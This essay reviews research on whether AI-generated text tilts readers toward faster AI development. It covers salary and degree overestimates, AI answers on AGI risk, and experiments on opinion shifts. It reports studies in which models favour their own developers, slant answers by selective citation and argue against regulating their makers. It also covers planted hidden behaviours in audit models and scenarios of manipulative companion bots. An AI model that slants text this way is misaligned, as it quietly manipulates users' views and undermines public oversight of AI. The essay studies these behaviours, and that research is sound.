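# Whether AI-generated text shifts readers' attitudes toward AI acceleration

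## What does the claim say, and what would make it true?

Large language models are programs that generate text by predicting which words should come next, based on patterns in an enormous body of earlier writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, as do many tools that summarise news, draft posts and answer search queries. Hundreds of millions of people now interact with AI-generated content every day, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments. Some of that content is about AI itself, such as what it can do, what harm it might cause, which careers it favours and what a proposed law would change. The claim is that such text leaves readers keener on faster AI development (or less keen on slowing it down) than they would otherwise be, without their noticing.

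That is really five claims, and each could fail while the others hold:

1. Text from language models has a pro-AI slant, meaning a systematic tilt toward one side through what it states, leaves out, stresses or ranks first.
2. People read enough of this text for the slant to matter.
3. Reading it shifts them, meaning that exposure to the text causes a change in their measured attitude.
4. They do not notice the slant, or do not notice their own change of view.
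5. The shift concerns the pace of AI development, rather than something nearby such as enjoying chatbots, and it lasts.

If each link has a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole chain has about a 17 per cent chance. The 70 per cent is made up, but the calculation helps guard against mistaking good evidence for one link for evidence of the rest. The Safety Report's figure is relevant to how many people the text reaches. It covers chat assistants, social media, customer service bots and companion apps together, and doesn't measure how much of any one person's reading comes from a model or how much of that is about AI. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) tested whether models favour AI in advice and numerical estimates, but left to future work whether this changes what users decide.

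The claim as stated requires that readers don't notice the slant. Unlike the claim's other conditions, this one could fail and most of what worries people would remain, because readers might notice the slant and shift their attitudes anyway. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) suggests this is possible, since it reported that recognising a model's political bias did not reduce the bias's effect on participants.

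### Who has voiced the worry

The idea that chatbots might sway the public on AI policy is older than ChatGPT. In August 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story of the near future. In it, chatbots learn to talk about themselves in whatever way training rewards, and some tech executives try to keep their systems from encouraging "higher taxes or more burdensome regulation". Many of their employees resist, and the executives succeed only some of the time.

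*Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes that was online by December 2021, describes a darker version of the claim. In her pessimistic scenario for ten years out, companies facing unfavourable regulation use companion bots to stir up sympathy by telling users that their AI friend is afraid of being modified or shut down. She also describes a less dramatic route that seems closer to the present claim, in which people come to rely on an assistant that is right about everyday matters and then let it filter their information, for instance by reading its personalised news summaries.

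Barnes was far from sure of this. She gave a 30 per cent chance that such an assistant would be technically possible early enough to matter, called her numbers "very made-up", and guessed that the whole persuasion threat was perhaps ten times smaller than the standard scenarios in which AI systems escape human control. Political canvassing seemed to have small effects, and people presumably evolved some resistance to manipulation by strangers. She still worried, mainly because a chatbot can give someone hours of personal attention. Such attention has always been scarce, and friends and spouses, who provide it, probably influence people far more than adverts do.

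In a comment under her essay, Kokotajlo described asking GPT-3, an early language model, five times for its opinion of an imagined bill to restrict persuasive chatbots. Two answers were in favour, two were against, and one was muddled. Five conversations with a long-obsolete model can't show how current models would answer. Kokotajlo drew a more interesting conclusion, that companies would not need to deliberately add arguments in chatbots' favour, because chatbots' opinions would start out mixed and then shift towards whichever ones training rewarded.

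He has since become less confident about the deliberate version. In an interview about his forecasts, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), he said he had "basically missed" on AI propaganda, though he was very uncertain about its true size. He said a company that wanted to produce it would train in "a very slight tilt", because a crude bias backfires, and that the tilt would be easier to find in its effect on people than in the wording of any single answer. He does not think companies are doing this. No whistleblower has come forward, and a company would have to measure whether users were changing their minds before it could train on that signal. Inspecting the text cannot rule out a tilt too slight to see there, which is one reason to run experiments on readers.

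A second group of worries doesn't require anyone to scheme. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence over their own institutions, treats culture as something that evolves. When AI systems write, spread and select cultural material, they create selection pressure that might favour ideas that are easy for AI systems to process or that benefit them. That material then enters the training data of later models. Companies that build AI also have ordinary commercial reasons to resist some regulation. *Memetic Capture* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which distorted culture distorts politics, which distorts regulation, which speeds up AI adoption, which distorts culture further.

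The loop is coherent, but the evidence offered for it is weak. *Memetic Capture* cites social media recommendation algorithms, which it blames for radicalising politics and shifting elections. Barnes considered the same technology and thought the impact of social-media persuasion was "probably overblown". Even if she was wrong, these algorithms rank posts rather than write them, and neither example involves views about AI.

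Other researchers have raised narrower parts of this concern. Trabelsi and colleagues worry that advice that keeps putting AI first narrows what people consider studying, working in or investing in. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) asks whether models that favour whatever carries their own name might also be biased toward "their own operation and even their own existence", but does not claim to have answered the question. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the criticism that human-like wording about AI feeds hype and may affect policy priorities. That criticism applies to human journalists as much as to chatbots, but a model repeats the same slant in very many places at once.

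### How a text can lean without a false sentence

Take an invented piece of news. A company releases a model that solves 60 per cent of a standard set of research problems, where its predecessor solved 40. In three of 200 safety tests it went beyond the permissions that the testers had set. A bill before the legislature would require outside testing before any such release, and the testing would take about three months. Here is one summary:

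> The new model solves 60 per cent of a standard set of research problems, up from 40 for its predecessor. A bill before the legislature would delay releases of this kind by about three months.

And here is another:

> The new model exceeded its permissions in three of 200 safety tests. A bill before the legislature would have outside testers examine models like it before release, which would take about three months.

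Both texts would pass a fact-check. One omits the capability gain, and the other omits the safety failures. They also describe the same bill differently, one as a delay and the other as an inspection. Someone who reads only one text has no other account to compare it with.

Neither summary proves a slant on its own, since a slant is a pattern. To find one, a researcher would need to have a model summarise many such stories and count which facts it repeatedly leaves out. The researcher would also need a baseline, because good news about AI may be more common or more important than bad news in the chosen stories. If so, a summariser that gave each side equal room would distort them. Trabelsi and colleagues address this problem by separating two ideas. They use "AI prominence" for how often and how high AI appears in a list of recommendations, for which no correct answer exists. They use "pro-AI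 bias" for favouring AI more than comparable non-AI cases would justify, and they test for it by checking numerical estimates against official records. The next section examines whether models have this bias.

### What an attitude toward AI acceleration is

An attitude toward AI acceleration is a person's view on whether AI development should speed up, stay at its present pace, slow down or stop. *Poll on De/Accelerating AI* is an informal poll posted for the "rationalists", an online community with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Its options range from never building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) to subsidising superintelligence everywhere, with no regulation. The options in between include pausing after a major disaster, pausing if AI begins to speed up AI research greatly, regulating heavily to keep progress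 very slow, and a neutral policy with no rules or subsidies.

The 2026 public dispute over pacing AI includes much of the range of attitudes toward acceleration. Some people want a pause as soon as possible. Others agree that a pause will be needed at some point but would rather save it for when the systems are more dangerous. Opponents of both groups see the effort to slow AI as a search for arguments to hold back a useful technology.

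Four other attitudes are easy to mistake for this one, the simplest being liking AI products. Of the big questions in the poll, voters most strongly supported pausing AI now if the whole world did so, but they also agreed fairly strongly that paying for AI is fine. Only about 30 people voted, and they were hardly typical, but they are enough to show that one person can hold both views.

Trusting chatbots is also separate from wanting AI development to go faster. A person may rely on one for tax questions and still think the industry is moving recklessly. Expecting AI to succeed is separate too. If a chatbot convinces a student that AI jobs pay extremely well, it has changed her forecast, but she might now want development to speed up, or she might want it slowed *because* she thinks AI will be so powerful. Support for particular rules is the most closely related attitude, but it can still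 differ from views on pace. The same voters who backed a global pause gave almost no support to a pause by one country alone, so if a survey asks only "should we pause AI?", the answers will mix opinions about speed with opinions about who else would stop.

If people come away from a study thinking AI is more useful or more impressive, that does not show that they want more of it sooner.

### Persuasion, manipulation and things nobody notices

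Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. The invented summaries fall between the two, because readers can inspect what the summaries include but not what they leave out.

Instructed persuasion differs from default output in intent. In instructed persuasion, someone has told the model to change a person's mind, through text or conversation. Default output is what a model writes when nobody has told it to take a side, and any influence it has may be wholly unintended. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies the subtle biases that a model may introduce by default when it edits people's posts or adds context to them. Someone who asks for tidier prose, for example, may get back a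 post that expresses a slightly different opinion. The paper also studies how a network can amplify these biases when the same model sits between many users.

Unnoticed influence is a shift in the views of someone who consciously read the words but did not notice their slant, or did not notice their own change of view. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the information scientist Mor Naaman says that few people realise chatbots are pushing them to think a certain way. Asking people whether they feel influenced is not enough to test that, and a later section covers the methods.

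In the strict sense, subliminal influence is a shift caused by a stimulus that the person did not consciously perceive, such as a word flashed on a screen too briefly to see. In everyday speech, "subliminal" also covers unnoticed influence from things people do perceive. The claim about AI text does not require the strict sense, because readers of a summary see every word of it. "Subliminal learning" is a technical term for one model passing traits to another through training data that appears unrelated to those traits. It describes how models learn from models' output and is not evidence about human readers.

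None of these labels settles whether an influence is bad. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes distinguishing beneficial from harmful influence as a central challenge. It proposes deliberative opinion polling as the standard, a process in which people give their views after balanced information and structured discussion. A reader who became more favourable to fast AI development after a chat may or may not have moved as she would have after such a discussion, and the word "shift" covers both cases.

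### How an experiment shows a shift

If a survey found that people who read a lot of AI-generated text were also the most enthusiastic about rapid AI progress, that would prove very little about whether the text changed their attitudes, because enthusiasts probably use chatbots more. An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning people to read the slanted text or to join a control group that gets no text, unrelated text or balanced text. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, prior enthusiasm and everything else, so any later difference larger than chance would produce comes from what they read.

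Researchers often record answers on a scale from 0 to 100, where 0 might mean that AI development should stop and 100 that it should go as fast as possible. If the group that read slanted summaries moves from an average of 50 to 54, and the control group moves from 50 to 51, the estimated shift is (54 − 50) − (51 − 50) = 3 points. An average shift of 3 could mean that everyone moved by 3 points, or that one reader in ten moved by 30 and the rest did not move. For comparison, Simon cites a large British study in which people who argued about politics with chatbots moved by around 10 points relative to a control group.

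Good studies are also preregistered, which means the researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect the data. Otherwise, a team could ask twenty unrelated questions about AI and report only the one where answers shifted. Even if the text had no effect, the chance that at least one of twenty independent tests would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold is about 64 per cent.

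Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* reports three preregistered experiments in which 4,829 American participants stated their support for a policy, read a short message, and stated their support again. Control groups read neutral text on an unrelated subject. This comparison is suitable for testing whether a message persuades, but it would not be enough to test the claim about AI acceleration, since any difference might come from reading about AI at all, in any tone. To isolate the effect of slant, the control group has to read a balanced account of the same news.

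## Does AI-generated text lean in favour of AI?

The clearest signs of a lean come from requests for advice. Trabelsi and colleagues sent 100 questions to 11 models, including 2026 versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Each question asked for a top five in investment, study, careers or startups, without mentioning AI. AI appeared in 75 per cent of the lists, usually in first place (average position 1.23). It was in nearly every study or startup list, but only 41 per cent of investment lists.

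Trabelsi and colleagues count this as prominence rather than bias, since AI might be the best field for a new company in 2026. The wording of the questions may also have raised the numbers. All of them asked for the top, best or most promising options right now, and the researchers cite concurrent work in which this kind of wording made models recommend AI more often. A question about secure or enjoyable careers might produce a different list.

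### Salaries and degrees

To test for bias, Trabelsi and colleagues took 1,002 AI jobs from US labour records and matched them with 1,002 other jobs from the same year, state, industry, occupation code and wage level. The models guessed each salary from the job title, the location and a few other details. Their guesses were 11.0 per cent too high for the AI jobs and 3.5 per cent too high for the others, a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

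The researchers then changed only the job titles. In 495 pairs, each with one AI job and one other job, the models estimated the pay for each job under both titles. The AI title raised the estimate by about 10 per cent. According to the records, the AI jobs in these pairs paid only 2.7 per cent more than the others, so the models seem to exaggerate a real difference.

The records, however, give the "prevailing wage", the going rate for an occupation in an area, which can be lower than what the employer actually pays. If employers top up that rate more for AI specialists than for colleagues with the same occupation code, a model that estimated actual pay perfectly would still appear to overrate AI jobs. The title swap has the same problem, because the 2.7 per cent premium comes from the same records.

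The test on degree programmes avoids the problem, since a count of degrees is just a count. Trabelsi and colleagues asked the models how many degrees and other credentials a programme had awarded in a given year, and compared 304 yearly records from AI programmes with 304 from neighbouring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. For each record they calculated

(1 + estimated number) ÷ (1 + actual number),

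where the added 1 keeps the ratio defined for programmes that awarded nothing. After adjustment for the previous year's numbers, the ratio was 28 per cent higher for AI programmes. If the models were exactly right about a computing programme with 19 graduates, for example, they would guess about 25 for an AI programme with 19.

That estimate is rough, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 to 46 per cent. It fell to about 15 per cent among programmes that had a record from the year before, so part of the excess may come from guesses about programmes with little history. All 11 models erred in AI's favour on both tests, but they share a lot of training data, so they aren't 11 independent confirmations. The degree result still makes it hard to attribute the whole pattern to the wage records.

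Optimism about AI careers does not imply support for faster AI development. A model that overestimates AI salaries might still write pessimistically about AI's effects on the world, so researchers have to ask models about those effects directly.

### What models answer about AGI and its dangers

In an early study, *Towards New Benchmark for AI Alignment & Sentiment Analysis in Socially Important Issues*, Bojić, Seychell and Čabarkapa (2025) gave a survey of 39 questions about AGI to seven models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard, and to three groups of people. The questions covered excitement, trust, safety, jobs and the chance that AGI would come to dominate, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5. All seven models were more positive than the people. The models' averages ranged from 3.32 to 4.12, while people averaged 2.97, almost exactly neutral. The models are now several generations old,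 so the result is mostly of historical interest, and an average over so many topics doesn't measure views on how fast AI should be developed.

Recent models' answers are less favourable to AI when the question is about extinction. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10 per cent, and in 88 per cent of answers the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

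The models' answers were more pessimistic than experts' by the median but less pessimistic by the mean. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in an earlier survey, the median was 5 per cent, half the models' figure. The researchers' mean was 16.2 per cent, against 10.2 for the models, because some researchers gave very high numbers. The models' answers also varied far less. The middle 90 per cent fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, compared with 0 to 70 for the researchers. Someone who gets similar numbers from three chatbots could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the experts agree.

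Kauk suspects that the models are mostly repeating what people have published, and 18 per cent of their explanations referred to sources such as surveys, experts and forecasters. But their estimates differ, with the typical estimate rising from 7.0 per cent among the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent among the most expensive, which tend to be more capable.

An estimated one in ten chance of catastrophe is hard to reconcile with the idea that models play down anything that might make people want to slow AI. Nor is it a slant against acceleration, since a person can accept the 10 per cent and still oppose a pause, for instance because they think a rival country would carry on. Kauk didn't ask about policy. Kauk also asked about the danger directly, and a model that answers "10 per cent" may still leave the danger out when it summarises a product launch.

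Models' questionnaire answers are a poor guide to that kind of writing, and perhaps to anything else the models do. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss questionnaire with 75 policy questions and found the left-of-centre lean that earlier researchers had reported. That lean did not predict how nine leading models voted on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two of the nine voted no on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike, which looks more like an aversion to change than a political lean. It is unclear how such an aversion would affect answers about AI, since both a new law and the technology itself are changes.

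Tick-box answers also can't show what a writer leaves out or puts first. For open-ended answers, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) uses four separate flags, which mark whether an answer treats one position as the only defensible one, uses loaded contrasts or uneven hedging, omits one side's facts, or makes moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. *IssueBench* (2025) supplies realistic requests whose answers could be flagged in this way. It combines 3,916 templates from real requests for writing help with 212 political issues, each framed in three ways, to make about 2.5 million prompts.

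The same method would work for questions about an AI pause or a testing bill, but Trabelsi, Bojić, Kauk and their colleagues did not use it for either. The claim about acceleration depends more on the answers to those questions than on any salary estimate.

### Loyalty to the developer

Audits of how models treat their own developers use tasks closer to ordinary writing. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) preregistered a test with 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and three models from each company. They asked the models to discuss the stories in 25 ways, such as giving context or assessing how a story reflects on the chief executive. Another model graded how favourable each answer was.

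Finke and Casper tested whether models are milder about their own makers' scandals, after accounting for how bad each scandal was and how mild each model is in general. On their scale, 0 means no such difference, and 1 means the model is entirely favourable to its maker and entirely unfavourable to everyone else. The estimates were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. They found no evidence of partiality for Alibaba, Meta or Google.

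One of the 25 prompts was a question about whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. Given an article about OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data, a DeepSeek model answered no and added, "Regulation should follow evidence, not competitive panic." Finke and Casper chose this example because it was unusually favourable, so it is weak evidence of how models typically answer. But it is an argument against regulation in a current model's default output, and many readers would find it sensible.

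Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, found something similar by changing only the name of a company. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop within five years. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic. In another, the user shares a tweet that tags a company and argues that language models won't lead to AGI, then asks how likely it is that *any* company will get there with language models. The tag should make no difference, but two recent Claude models gave higher probabilities when it was Anthropic's. GPT models showed no such bias in either test, and Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

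A third test shows that an answer can be slanted without containing a false sentence. The user has an interesting job and an offer of a duller, better-paid one, and asks only for relevant research papers with short summaries. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can make a dull job more meaningful in 50 per cent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, and in 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper were also more encouraging about the move when the offer came from Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in about 55 per cent of its answers about an Anthropic offer, whereas most of the other models did so in less than 1 per cent of theirs.

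Betley and colleagues warn against ranking companies by these results, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models and the effects are often small. The two audits also disagree about OpenAI, perhaps because commenting on a scandal is a different task from making a forecast. At each of the four companies where Finke and Casper detected an effect, the newest model was the least biased. Newer models could really be less biased, or they could be better at recognising a test.

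A chatbot can favour its developer without favouring AI in general. If its answers excuse that company but are harsh about the other six, readers might come away with a worse opinion of the industry. Bias toward the developer would matter most when a proposed rule targets that company, as in the DeepSeek example.

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito and colleagues, 2025), cited by Trabelsi and colleagues, reports that language models also favour text written by language models. This preference is separate from what the text is about, but it could matter if models increasingly choose which articles people see. Any slant in AI-written articles would then reach more readers than the same slant in articles by people.

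### Slant that appears only in some contexts

All these audits use a fixed set of questions, so they may miss a slant that appears only outside it. AuditBench is a collection of test models with deliberately planted habits, and one of them is sceptical of AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested a method for exposing such habits on that model. The results went beyond the documented habit and included advocacy of rapid AGI deployment and dismissal of precautionary safety reviews. Because the habit was planted, it is not evidence that commercial models have a similar one. But an auditor could ask about AI regulation in general, get balanced answers, and miss a slant that appears once a user pastes in a bill.

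Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, argue that slants may depend on particular phrasings or on who the user seems to be. They built test models with ten kinds of hidden behaviour and found that automatic detectors failed when the behaviour was rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that one answer in 1,000 is slanted, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of slanted answers but also flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 answers it will flag about 51, of which about one is slanted. Averages over many answers are easier to measure, as Betley and colleagues did, but only if the researcher already knows which two conditions to compare.

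A chatbot can show a different bias from the model it runs on. *Relative Bias* (2025) put ten questions about Meta to Meta's public chatbot and to Llama 4, the openly available model behind it. The chatbot's answers differed markedly from those of other companies' models, but Llama 4's did not. Finke and Casper likewise found no partiality in Meta's models, which they reached through a developer interface rather than the chatbot. By contrast, adding the standing instructions from Claude's public website often greatly reduced bias in a separate test by Betley and colleagues, which examined whether a promised donation to a good cause skews a model's estimates.

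### Where a slant could come from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models learn to present AI as promising from enthusiastic public writing about it. Standing instructions that identify the model as an AI assistant might strengthen this tendency, as might training on human ratings that reward ambitious or agreeable answers. Later models could then pick it up from AI-written text. They did not test these ideas. The influence of public writing seems the most natural explanation for the salary and degree results, and it would also explain Kauk's, since public writing about AI contains both the hype and the surveys about extinction.

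The later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant can make a model's outlook less positive. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave two versions of Llama 3.1, one from before that training and one from after it, a survey about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. The raw version scored within the human range on three of the four scales and just below it on the fourth. The assistant version scored lower on the good, safe and alive scales. None of the scales concerns AI, but comparing a model before and after this training is the right way to find out where a slant enters.

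Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, swapped names in otherwise identical sentences and found that training models to follow instructions reduced bias, while making them larger increased it. Models also rated defence and pharmaceutical firms less favourably than other firms on the same evidence. They may also be biased for or against the AI industry.

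Developers' rules for their models mostly favour neutrality. OpenAI forbids its assistant to pursue its own agenda through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", yet Finke and Casper found some partiality in OpenAI's models. Anthropic asks Claude to be even-handed on political topics, but also to be "quite cautious" about harms to Anthropic, including harms to its reputation. Finke and Casper suggest that this instruction may be a cause of partiality. It concerns harms caused by Claude's own actions, so it doesn't directly cover playing down a news story, though training might lead Claude to generalise it that far. Finke and Casper also consider whether the cause could be company documents in the training data, or a goal of protecting the developer that the model formed unintentionally. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

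### Favourable compared with what?

Official records are the best baseline, but they exist only for matters of fact, so they can't be used to judge whether a text is too enthusiastic about a new model.

Public opinion is one substitute standard. In *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), respondents placed AI on a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), and the average was 56.7. About 77 per cent were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and about 70 per cent were worried about the risks, so a text that reflected their views would cover both. But the public can be wrong, and a British average is an odd standard for readers in India or Brazil. Expert opinion has the problem shown in Kauk's figures, where the mean and the median lead to opposite conclusions.

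*Relative Bias* compares each model with other models, which are an easy baseline. This comparison can expose an outlier, but not a slant that all the models share. All eleven models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overrated AI, so each would look normal compared with the other ten.

Swapping names is a good way to test for bias between companies, because the name shouldn't affect the answer. The test is harder to apply to AI itself, because AI differs from other technologies in ways that might justify some difference in the answer. A researcher could take a story about compulsory safety testing, replace "AI model" with "medicine" or "aircraft", and check whether the summary still describes the testing as a delay. If it doesn't, the original summary may lean in favour of AI.

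*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) instead counts an answer as neutral when people on both sides approve of it to a similar degree. By that standard, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, but Grok's did not. Applying the test to the pace of AI development would require judges who want a pause and judges who want acceleration, since American party affiliation is a poor guide to who holds either view.

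This seems the most promising baseline for writing about AI policy, but text that both camps approve of can still be vague or inaccurate. *IssueBench* also rightly acknowledges that a model should take a consistent stance on some issues. If a proposed law would delay releases by three months, or a model exceeded its permissions in a safety test, a fair summary has to include that fact even if one camp would prefer to leave it out.

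## Do opinions shift when the AI is not visibly trying to persuade?

Even if models favour AI, this affects public opinion only if slanted text changes what people think. Researchers have tested this mostly on political topics. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) gave 1,912 Americans short accounts of two historical events: the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and student protests in 1968 that led to the first departments of ethnic studies. Some participants read Wikipedia's accounts. Others read accounts by GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers had asked it to write as a historian and teacher, but not to take a side.

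After reading each account, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal). Readers of the default GPT-4o accounts averaged 3.57, and readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47.

The difference is a tenth of a point. Dividing it by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary, gives an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.14. If someone picked one reader at random from each group, the GPT-4o reader would be the more liberal about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the texts had made no difference. Shu and colleagues describe the difference as a move from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is.

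Two other groups read accounts that the researchers had deliberately slanted by giving GPT-4o a set of liberal or conservative opinions to write from. Readers of the liberal accounts averaged 3.67, and readers of the conservative ones averaged 3.36. So the default accounts, for which nobody had requested a slant, had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. All the accounts were factually accurate.

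Because everyone read about the same two events, being reminded of strikes and student protests can't explain the difference. But the experiment had no group that read nothing, so it can't show whether GPT-4o's accounts moved readers to the left, Wikipedia's moved them to the right, or both.

The evidence for the default effect is also rather weak. If the four groups were about the same size, the difference was only a little over twice its standard error (the typical size of a difference that chance alone would produce). The researchers found no significant default effect among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analysed each group separately. These analyses could easily miss a real effect this small, since each comparison includes far fewer people. However, a further statistical analysis moderately favoured no effect in each of the three political groups, which is hard to square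 with the overall result. The evidence for an effect of the deliberately liberal accounts is stronger, since they shifted opinions in all three groups.

Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, had half expected to find no effect. In PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, he suggests that the accounts had an effect because few participants knew much about the events. He thinks accounts of the September 11 attacks would probably not have had one, since many people already have firm views about them. The article on the experiment doesn't report an awareness check, so the experiment is evidence about whether default text can shift readers' views, but not about whether readers notice.

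### When people use AI to write their opinions

A lot of AI text reaches readers under a person's name. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects what readers think the person believes. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each proposal, they also listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and the participant could edit it until it reflected their opinion.

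The writers edited the AI's version only 23 per cent of the time, usually lightly, and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better than their own version did.

Some 10,000 people who had not been told that AI was involved rated paragraphs written with and without AI help on 0-to-100 scales. AI help made the writers seem more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points), more confident (7.8) and more optimistic (9.6), and made their paragraphs seem much more informative (23.4). When a model improved or rewrote the writer's full paragraph, the distortion was about half as large as when it worked only from the writer's rating.

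Röttger and colleagues then tried to prevent this in follow-up studies, which brought the totals to 2,939 writers and 11,091 readers. Warning writers that AI tends to make their opinions look more extreme did not reliably change how often they edited or preferred the AI text. Telling the model to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference either. The researchers cut the added extremity by more than half when they generated several drafts and used models trained on readers' ratings to choose the one closest to the writer's stance. But writers then preferred the AI text only 49 per cent of the time, down from 59 per cent, perhaps because the chosen drafts also sounded less clear and less confident. A company that wants people to like its writing tool therefore has little reason to use this method.

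In June 2026, 7,996 new readers stated their views before and after reading paragraphs from the main study. Paragraphs written with AI help moved them 1.41 points further towards the writer's position than the same writers' unaided paragraphs did. Another 802 readers played a game in which they could entrust up to 20 pence of real money to each paragraph's writer. They entrusted about 1.6 pence more to writers who had used AI.

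The 1.41 figure is an average over a selected set of paragraphs, half from the pairs where AI had changed readers' impressions most and half from the pairs where it had changed them least. The AI versions had an advantage of 2.87 points in the pairs with the most change and no significant advantage in the pairs with the least. Röttger and colleagues conclude that the extra persuasion comes specifically from AI that distorts. That may be right, but a simpler possibility is that the larger gap partly reflects some unusually poor human writing, since in their data AI changed impressions most where the human paragraph was weak.

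This extra persuasion helps whichever position the writer already holds, so it doesn't inherently favor AI acceleration. If equal numbers of people argued for and against a pause in AI development, and all of them used chatbots to write, the two effects would roughly cancel out. They wouldn't cancel if people who are keen on AI also use it more to write their posts, which seems likely, though this study did not examine it. The added optimism could favor one side by making worried posts about AI sound more hopeful, but the effect on how much fear the writers seemed to express was tiny (less than one point).

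### An earlier experiment with voters

People can also encounter a model's slant in conversation. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Hidden Persuaders*, before the 2024 US presidential election, when Joe Biden was still the expected Democratic candidate. They first asked 18 models about Biden's and Donald Trump's policies, and found a slant that came partly from refusals to answer. The models refused 36 per cent of questions about the negative effects of Biden's policies, but only 17 per cent of those about Trump's.

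The researchers then had 695 registered voters each hold a five-exchange conversation with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo. They asked the models to discuss the candidates' policies, but did not ask them to persuade anyone. Before and after the conversation, the voters divided 100 points between the candidates according to how far they leaned towards each. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4.

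Biden's lead in the sample rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, which sounds far more dramatic than the underlying shift in opinion. The lead grew so much because participants who started at exactly 50 counted as new Biden voters if they moved even slightly towards him. About a quarter of these neutral participants did.

A control group of 240 voters wrote down their thoughts on political questions without talking to a model. People who had chatted with one gave Biden about 1.5 to 2.3 points more than the control group did, depending on the model. But the control group received no information, so the difference could come from the slant, from learning about the policies, or from something else about the conversation. Potter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

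The slant may have mattered for undecided people, since neutral participants moved further when the model was more favourable to Biden. Among Trump supporters, though, Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, had the least effect, raising their average score for Biden from 6.8 to 7.6. GPT-4, the least pro-Biden, raised it from 8.2 to 11.5. Some Trump supporters noticed the slant, complained about it and became more committed to Trump. This fits Kokotajlo's view that a crude bias backfires, and suggests that a mild slant could shift opponents more than a strong one.

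The researchers also asked how people's feelings about AI had changed. Of 58 Trump supporters who moved away from Trump, only two came to see AI less favourably, as did 32 of those who kept or increased their support for him. People may have liked AI more because it gave them good arguments, or they may have been readier to accept its arguments because they were enjoying the conversation. These answers don't show what people thought about the pace of AI development. People who were more excited than concerned about AI at the start also shifted more towards Biden than others. If that holds for other topics, AI-generated text may have the most influence on people who already think well of AI.

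### Autocomplete that argues for one side

The largest shifts in this literature occur in people who write with AI. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) developed the basic experiment in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences for a mock Reddit discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. When any of the others paused, GPT-3 suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word by pressing a key. A hidden instruction made the model argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

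Writers whose assistant made suggestions favouring social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts that social media is good, and a critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. More importantly, in a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group. The effect sizes were 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one.

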